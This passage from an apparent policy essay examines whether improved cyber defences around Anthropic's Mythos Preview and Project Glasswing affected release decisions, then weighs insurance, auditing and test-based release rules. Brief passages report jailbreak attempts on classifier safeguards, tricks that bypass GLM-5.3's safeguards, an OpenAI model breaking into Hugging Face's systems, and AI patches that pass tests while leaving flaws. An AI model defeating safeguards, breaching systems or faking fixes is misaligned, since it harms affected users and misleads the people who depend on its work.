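The behaviour of banks, oil producers and reactor owners is only indirect evidence of how AI developers would behave. More direct evidence would be a case in which a developer held back a dangerous model, then released it because society's defences had improved. The closest case began in 2026, when Anthropic restricted a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems and published its reasons. Meanwhile, outsiders were trying to repair the software that such a model could attack.

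### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack, and combine them into a complete attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a similar jump over previous models in the simulated attacks mentioned earlier.

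In the system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that these skills could help attackers as well as defenders if the model became widely available, so it gave the model to a few partners for defensive work. Anthropic did not mention lawsuits or lost customers as reasons, though a company would be unlikely to admit those fears publicly. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, describes the model as the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public. So at least one developer has shown some caution that outside defences could reduce, despite the objection that safety concerns hardly slow developers down.

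Project Glasswing, the defensive programme, began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source code, starting with the systems that most other software depends on. Anthropic promised up to $100m of free use and gave $4m to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organizations, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

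From the start, Anthropic tied wider release of the model to better safeguards on the model itself, which would "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) described the same condition. Those safeguards are the developer's own precautions, so they are not a safety net. Anthropic did not promise to keep the model private until the partners had finished their repairs. If it followed its stated plan, better patching alone would not have led to a release.

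### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has proposed a general strategy that Glasswing resembles. The first company to reach a dangerous capability usually spends a great deal, but the cost then falls until almost anyone can reach it. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use this buffer to prepare, because trying to stop the spread forever would fail and would require intrusive controls.

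This strategy can make a later release depend partly on defences. Suppose that rivals will release a comparable model in nine months, and that defenders need a year to repair the most important software. A developer that waits the full year gives defenders little extra protection in the last three months, because attackers can already use a rival's model. If better tools let defenders finish in six months, a developer that was waiting for them could release its model three months before its rivals. In this example, faster repairs bring the release forward only if defenders finish before rivals release their models.

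As with other defences, the danger is that developers will overestimate how much protection these fixes provide. A developer might release a model after defenders have fixed well-known software but before they have fixed the obscure program that runs a town's water pumps.

In April, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years. In June, it expected many other companies to have models similar to its own within 6 to 12 months. If both forecasts were right, other companies would have such models long before the defensive work was done, and the state of society's defences would have little influence on when the capability became public.

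### The wider release in June

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now robust enough.

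Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When one flags a request about hacking, for example, an older and weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a trick that would get round the safeguards on almost any request, known as a "universal jailbreak", and didn't find one. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners only.

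Anthropic cited Glasswing, which had helped defenders secure important software, as an example of the good that such models can do. It did not argue that the public could now cope with an unprotected version, and its decision to keep Mythos 5 restricted suggests it didn't believe this. The sequence of events is therefore consistent with Anthropic releasing a model because its own precautions had improved.

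Glasswing could still have made the decision to release the model easier. A company that is unsure whether its classifiers will work may worry less about a failure if Apple and Microsoft have spent two months fixing their own software. This could have influenced Anthropic without the company mentioning it or even noticing. But nothing in Anthropic's announcement shows that it did, and a similar company without such partners might have released the model on the same day.

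Soon afterwards, a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to both models, though it later restored it. A government can therefore compensate when a developer becomes less cautious, at least when the developer still runs the model on computers it controls.

### Tiered access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI took a similar approach to its own hacking-capable models. In April, Axios reported, citing an anonymous source, that the company was finishing a model like Mythos and would offer it only to a small set of companies through its existing programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. By June, OpenAI was giving unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI also started Project Daybreak to fix flaws in widely used software with its partners.

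In October, Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three tiers. Security professionals can apply for the level of access that suits their work, and Glasswing's members moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

With tiered access, a developer decides in stages who can use what, rather than deciding once whether to release a model. Tiers give defenders the head start that Landolt and colleagues found valuable. They also let a developer expand access without announcing a general release. Glasswing grew from roughly 50 organizations to about 200 in two months, and Anthropic has written that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. Each new user can help with defence, but a criminal could also steal that user's password. If a developer admits more users because it thinks society is better defended, the added risk could build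 up gradually, and outsiders who watch only for big public launches would miss it.

Two developers reached much the same arrangement within a few months, though each could have gained customers by being less strict, which suggests some shared caution. The arrangement may also have been good business. Banks and software companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their systems, and once partners' free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge them two and a half times what it later charged the public for Fable 5.

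### Whether the defences were ready

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking, reporting and patching them.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the results through a public ledger of flaws Anthropic has found in open-source software. According to his figures, reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger listed 7,349 of 37,966 findings by 2 November.

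| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

On these figures, maintainers (the people who look after open-source software, often as volunteers) had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between early September and early November but marked only 15 more as fixed.

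However, the ledger undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, about 12% of the 5,087 reported, whether or not they replied to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, one April release from the browser maker Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. That is more than the ledger's total. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it has some interest in criticizing a competitor's list.

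Some of the remaining reports may not need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. Bad reports still weaken society's defences, because rejecting them takes time away from real flaws. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had managed to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

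AI may not remove this bottleneck soon. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password company 1Password, asked one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model to patch six complex flaws. Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program worked, and some passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. The sample was small and the flaws were difficult, but a patch that only appears to work could give a developer false confidence.

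The numbers therefore show that a large backlog of unfixed flaws remained in open-source software five months after Fable 5's release, but not how dangerous those flaws were or how much of the world's important software was still exposed. Garrity found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, but people usually wait for a patch before publishing a flaw, so this reveals little about the unpatched ones. The figures also can't show what Anthropic believed when it released Fable 5, but they make it less likely that Anthropic released the model because defenders had finished their work.

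Anthropic later responded to the slow repairs by giving maintainers less time. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 it will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Some serious flaws had already passed the old deadline without becoming public. Anthropic's reason was that other models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping them secret protects people for less time. The company gave up some restraint because it had become less useful, even though the defences were not ready.

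### Competition as the rival explanation

The same reasoning could explain the release of Fable 5. If rivals will soon offer a comparable model, a developer that holds its own back loses customers and protects the public only briefly. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked too many harmless requests. It didn't name competition as a reason, but it expected similar models within a year, so it had an obvious motive to hurry.

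By September, the Chinese company Zhipu had released the weights of GLM-5.3, which was almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They described the limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders, which was now over. Counting from April, defenders had had about five months, slightly less than the shortest time Anthropic had forecast in June.

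Zhipu's decision is hard to interpret because the company may have thought that society could cope, wanted customers, or cared little about misuse abroad. Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Defences may have been working, but attackers may need more time, or may have carried out attacks that nobody has traced to the model.

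Developers' written policies also take competition into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Better defences don't trigger this clause, but they could make the last condition easier to meet. If a rival released a model that could hack hospitals, OpenAI might relax its own safeguards more readily if hospitals had just improved their security.

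In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two months later it held back Mythos Preview anyway. A footnote in the system card states that the policy did not require this, and the card rates the model's overall risk of catastrophe as low. Anthropic could therefore reverse the restriction without breaking its own rules. This makes the restriction more sensitive to whatever influences the company at the time, such as a rival's launch or a reassuring report about patches.

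### Moonshot's more cautious release

Better defences do not always make developers bolder. In October 2026, after large companies had spent six months using AI to repair their software, the Chinese company Moonshot took an extra precaution with its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the weights, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

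Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that launch announcements rarely describe deliberately weakening a model so frankly. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, it had to take its precautions before releasing them. According to ITPro, Anthropic had tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7, even though it kept that model's weights private.

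The precaution was real but modest. It lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the released version was still much better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model. The older model scored 33% on the same test, 48 points lower. Moonshot took more care with this release than it might have, but the release still added to the total danger. Taken separately, the two differences in score would suggest opposite conclusions about whether the company was growing more cautious or bolder.

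Moonshot's motives are also uncertain. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. Moonshot may have shared those fears, or wanted to avoid the criticism that Zhipu had just received. Foreign customers and regulators might also have objected to a stronger hacking model. Any of these pressures could have outweighed the effect of better defences, so the case doesn't show that better defences had no effect.

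### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect

The study of American state deposit insurance could compare insured banks with uninsured ones in the same states, but no such comparison is possible here because no group of AI developers faces a less protected world. A patch to Windows, for example, protects people whichever developer's model an attacker uses. Comparing developers' behaviour before and after the defences appeared is also hard, because the safeguards on models, the rivals and the government's attitude all changed within the same few months as the defences.

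Anthropic also helped to create the defences. A developer that plans to release a dangerous model has good reason to organize repairs first, so releases would tend to follow improvements in defence even if the improvements had no effect on the decision to release. Glasswing might still affect which safeguards a developer later removes.

Comparing different dangers within one company may be more informative. Glasswing improved defences against hacking but did nothing to protect people from engineered viruses. If those defences had made Anthropic bolder, it should have relaxed its hacking safeguards sooner than its biological ones. In June it blocked both kinds of request for ordinary users, and planned to lift each set of safeguards for a small group of vetted experts. That shows no sign of an effect, but a few months may be too short for one to appear. Even if Anthropic did relax its hacking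 safeguards first, the reason could be that security teams need hacking tools to repair software, not that anyone felt safer.

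## Conditions that would keep developers cautious

A safety net is less likely to make AI developers careless if they still have something to lose, or if someone else can stop a dangerous release. The table lists six conditions that would help. The first four apply to safety nets that pay for harm, and the last two to defences that reduce it.

| Condition | Who could impose it | How it could fail | What it costs |
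|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps a share of every loss | Legislatures, or insurers through their contracts | The share is too small, or courts make someone else pay | Money that the developer has to hold in reserve |
| Its payments rise with the danger it creates | Insurers, or a government that sells a backstop | Nobody can measure the danger | Inspections, and high premiums for unfamiliar systems |
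| Someone with money at stake inspects it | Legislatures, by making insurance compulsory | Disasters are so rare that lenient inspectors prosper for years | Outsiders' access to company secrets |
| It loses protection if it doesn't meet standards | Legislatures and insurers | The standards miss the real danger | Victims who may go unpaid |
| Outsiders test a defence before a release relies on it | Regulators | Attackers find what the testers missed | Delay |
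| Release rules don't loosen merely because a defence exists | Regulators, or developers in their own policies | Rivals with looser rules win customers | Some useful releases that come later |

A developer doesn't need to meet all of these conditions. If it pays a premium that fully reflects the danger, for example, there is less need for it to bear a large share of each loss.

### How much the developer has to keep

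In the worked example, a developer with $100bn can gain $0.6bn from an early release that carries a 1% chance of a $500bn disaster. It waits only if a disaster would cost it at least $60bn. A safety net that left it to bear only a tenth of its $100bn loss, or $10bn, would not make it wait. The share a developer must bear to stay cautious depends on how tempting the release is, so no single percentage would suit every case.

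The largest developers now have enough money to cover large claims for harm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131bn on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800bn on computing, so much of that money might be gone before victims could claim it. A law could require developers to post a bond to cover such claims, as Texas did with oil producers, though this would be hardest on small companies.

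Making developers keep a share of the loss also means little until courts decide who is liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But there are few precedents on whether the company that designs an AI agent or the one that uses it should pay. If courts usually held the company using the agent liable, the developer would lose very little.

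Payments that rise with the danger could make up for a developer's small share of the losses. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests that insurers base premiums on what they can observe before anything goes wrong, such as a model's test results and how widely people can use it. Insurers would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for letting outsiders examine their models.

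However, an insurer can't lose more than it has. One with $20bn would charge about $0.2bn to cover a 1% chance of disaster, whether the damage was $20bn or $500bn. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, and he wants the government to oversee those risks directly. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

### Inspectors who pay for their mistakes

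Recent laws and bills rely more on auditors than on insurers. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve up to five such organizations in a pilot program. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

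Weil sees the same weakness here as in California's SB 813, because developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors might be lenient to win business, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 crisis with companies that sold complex investments. A government could take away a lenient auditor's licence, but it would need the expertise it had hoped to outsource to tell which auditors were lenient.

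Supporters of private auditing often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they were paying for the buildings that burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but they want rigorous ones because a faulty product would hurt their own customers. Many people harmed by AI would not be the developer's customers, so he wants the inspector to be an insurer that would have to compensate them.

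Insurers' inspections are a weaker check when disasters are rare. If a developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, its insurer has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. An executive at the insurer could win business with lenient inspections and retire before the company had to pay for a disaster. Smaller accidents might expose a bad inspector sooner. Weil notes that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems because of weak safeguards and containment, and that the same weaknesses could contribute to something far worse.

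An inspector also needs to be able to penalize a developer that ignores its advice. A conditional safe harbour allows this by withholding legal protection, but Weil warns that developers would then do only what earns the protection, instead of reducing risk in any way they can. This concern is plausible, since the rescued American banks took risks that their capital ratios didn't show. Trout and colleagues also warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies.

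Cancelling a developer's insurance after an accident could leave the victims with nothing. The law could instead make the insurer pay the victims first, then let it recover the money from a developer that had broken the policy's terms.

### Trout's insurance mandate

Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance would meet several of these conditions. It is easiest to understand when compared with the version Trout rejects.

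| | Broad, shallow mandate | Trout's preferred mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and companies that use their models | A few of the most advanced developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude many risks | Insurers can't exclude attacks with biological or similar weapons, or failures of critical infrastructure |
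| Eligible insurers | Almost any, including a developer's own captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no captive that covers just its owner |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for the new business under the broad mandate. They would keep prices down to win customers and collect data, then adjust them as claims came in. This is reasonable for claims such as those from a chatbot mistakenly promising refunds, but an insurer can't learn about catastrophes by waiting for one. It would also have little reason to study them for a $100m policy. One insider told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group, and at worst give the job to someone who was already busy.

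The narrow mandate concentrates on catastrophes because many product faults already hurt developers in ordinary competition. But insurers probably wouldn't sell the cover it requires. After talking to some of them, Trout thinks they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail much above $500m.

The government would therefore have to get a new insurer started. Trout proposes that it encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, which would pool their money to provide the cover. The mutual would be the better option. It should be cheaper, since it would return any surplus to its members, and it could borrow its members' engineers and would probably invest more in safety. Either insurer would probably have no competitors that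 could profit from its safety work.

A captive insurer is owned by the company it covers, so it would not inspect a developer independently. Trout adds that if the largest companies could use captives, the other developers might be unable to find insurance.

Trout has since developed the idea with two colleagues at AIUC. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026), they propose that the mutual enforce standards, review members' accidents and pool safety research. They argue that lawsuits alone won't be enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement between lawyers instead of an expert investigation.

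A policy of this size would do little to deter an early release through its premium. In the worked example, an insurer with perfect information would charge an extra $0.02bn to cover $2bn of the damage from an early release, a thirtieth of what the developer stands to gain. The mandate would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse cover, and this would work only if the law stopped uninsured developers from releasing models. A mutual insurer might hesitate to refuse a member, or be too quick to refuse a successful rival.

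Making developers pay for each other's disasters would give them more reason to police one another, as the early bank groups in Indiana and Ohio did. According to a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this shared liability would also make more money available to victims and might lead developers to set up their own mutual insurer. The drawback, as with nuclear power, is that each developer would pay less for its own accidents.

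Even good insurance could increase the amount of AI in use. CSIS promotes insurance as "an accelerator, not a brake" on adoption. If insurance doubled the number of companies using AI agents, each agent would have to be less than half as dangerous for the total danger to fall.

### Objections to the mandate

Critics doubt that anyone can price the risk. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has told investors a catastrophe could cause losses beyond what insurers can cover. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty, and that an insurer can require specific precautions even when it can't calculate an exact premium. Weil adds that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses.

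The government could help insurers prepare. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for severe AI risks. This would at least make insurers think about disasters they might otherwise overlook, though they still wouldn't know whether their estimates were right.

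Investors could provide some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. They would lend money at high interest and lose it if a specified disaster happened. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers to adopt tougher standards. Trout and colleagues are less hopeful, because the bonds are expensive (the full payout has to be kept in reserve) and provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance. Investors would also need someone to inspect the developers first, so bonds can't replace an insurer's work.

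The second objection is that insurers would lobby to limit what developers owe. Trout answers that victims' lawyers lobby too, that courts often award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. These replies are weaker for a mutual insurer, because its owners would be some of the richest companies in the world and would have their own reasons to want less liability.

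Private inspection could also crowd out public regulation, leaving the government with too little expertise of its own. Trout takes this concern seriously but notes that insurers sometimes help bring about regulation, as they did with airbags. The threat of government action can also keep private inspectors strict, but only if the government has experts who can recognize a bad inspection. Even with the mandate, the government would also need experts to oversee the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect.

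### Defences that are hard to use up

An insurer can charge a developer for taking more risk, but nobody charges the developer when society improves its defences, so it matters which defences society chooses. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell recommends work that developers can't quickly exploit. If a new defence protects people now, but the more dangerous system it might encourage is three years away, society gets at least three years of extra safety.

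Trammell also prefers measures that make already planned systems safer without making far more dangerous ones attractive. In the earlier example from his model, doubling the safety work for every possible system reduced the chance of survival from 61% to 47%. If the extra work instead helps only with systems no more capable than the one the developer had already chosen, the developer gains nothing by choosing a more capable one, and the chance of survival rises to 78%.

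Few real defences stop working at such a convenient point, but some come close, such as the phishing filter discussed earlier. Trammell warns against applying this advice on its own. If many people are already working on the systems closest to release, extra work on them may replace what others would have done, and more advanced systems may need the work more.

Trammell also suggests preferring protections that work better than people think. Extreme secrecy would rarely help with safety techniques that a developer has to use itself, but it could work for outside defences. For example, a water company can repair its pumps without telling any AI developer. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the repairs work. He also offers more direct alternatives, such as a legal limit on capabilities, or tests that show a developer it has underestimated the danger.

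### A release rule based on tests

In the worked example, one developer believed defences had cut the damage from a disaster to $50bn, when they had cut it only to $250bn. A regulator could prevent this mistake by counting only the reduction in damage measured in tests. Suppose the defence is a programme to repair hospitals' and power companies' computers. Before the release, independent testers use the new model to attack copies of a random sample of these computers, and estimate that half of the original damage would still occur.

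| What the rule counts | Expected damage from early release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, because there are no tests yet | $5bn | Wait |
| The defence as the developer imagines it | $0.5bn | Release |
| The defence as the testers measured it | $2.5bn | Wait |

The rule allows early release only if the expected damage is less than the $0.6bn gain. The testers would therefore have to find that the defence cut the damage by at least 88%, to $60bn or less.

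Waiting for the test costs little compared with the loss that early release could cause. Releasing early would leave society $0.1bn better off if the defence worked as well as the developer believed, but $1.9bn worse off if it prevented only half of the damage. If these are the only two possibilities, trusting the developer makes sense only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. Large benefits to users would lower that threshold.

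Publishing the test results alone might stop this developer. But as the original example showed, accurate information would not stop it if the defence had halved the chance of disaster instead of the damage. The rule therefore has to count everyone's losses, and someone other than the developer has to enforce it.

Defences also need repeated testing. Bernardi and colleagues recommend measuring how well each adaptation works after its introduction, then expanding, changing or dropping it. They also recommend releasing models in stages, which would let a regulator see how a defence performs while few people have access. Approval could expire whenever the developer released a stronger model, since the old test would be weak evidence that the defence could stop new attacks.

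A rule like this lets a developer release more when a defence works, but it shouldn't also permit more danger. If regulators began to accept $3bn of expected damage because society had become "resilient", the developer in the example could release its model even though the test went badly.

Competition will put pressure on developers to release more dangerous models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could hurt its position against rivals. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down alone. A rule that covered every leading developer would remove much of this disadvantage, but no single government can impose one worldwide.

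### Countries with weaker defences

A test can also mislead if it covers only the developer's own country. Suppose $300bn of the original damage would fall on rich countries, whose defences prevent 90% of it, and $200bn on countries with no defences. The total falls to $230bn, so early release still has an expected cost of $2.3bn. A regulator that looked only at the rich countries would see an expected cost of $0.3bn and allow the release. Dollar figures may also understate the harm elsewhere, because a ruined home or business is valued at fewer dollars where prices and incomes are low.

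Poorer countries often can't adapt in time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that adaptation depends on institutions with enough money and technical skill. A country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore power after a cyberattack, and one with weak hospitals will struggle to contain an engineered virus. Less dramatic harm could last for years. For example, if criminals using AI kept breaking into a new digital banking system, people might go back to cash.

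Resilience in a rich country is not a good reason to release a model worldwide, even though some defences also protect other countries. A software patch can protect computers anywhere if someone installs it, and governments can buy security services from abroad if they are willing to depend on foreign companies. Places with few computer networks may also be less vulnerable to hacking, though not to a biological virus.

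A regulator could require evidence that the defences work wherever the model will be available, or make the developer help pay for them. It could also limit the release to protected countries, but this would deny everyone else the model's benefits, including help with medicine and defence. The regulator would also answer to voters at home, who might not want to delay the release to protect people abroad.

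### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can restrict access to a model after a defence fails only if it has not published the weights. Suppose attackers find a way round a defence, and each month that the model remains available without a working defence carries a 0.1% chance of the $500bn disaster. If the developer withdraws the model after a month, the expected damage is $0.5bn. If the weights are public and society needs two years to build a new defence, the expected damage is about $12bn.

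Open models have benefits that this calculation leaves out. Bernardi and colleagues mention more innovation, outside scrutiny and less concentration of power. But a defence has to be much more durable to justify publishing weights than to justify offering a service the developer can switch off.

Weil proposes that insurers reassess a developer that decides to publish its model's weights, so they could charge more or refuse cover. But liability policies usually last a year, and copies of the model could circulate for decades. The law could require the developer to buy several years of cover before publication, perhaps matching the five years of liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

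A developer could also offer the model through its own service first, and publish the weights only after the defences had held up for some time. The testers would still need to attack those defences using a version of the model without its safeguards, because someone will probably remove the safeguards once the weights are public.
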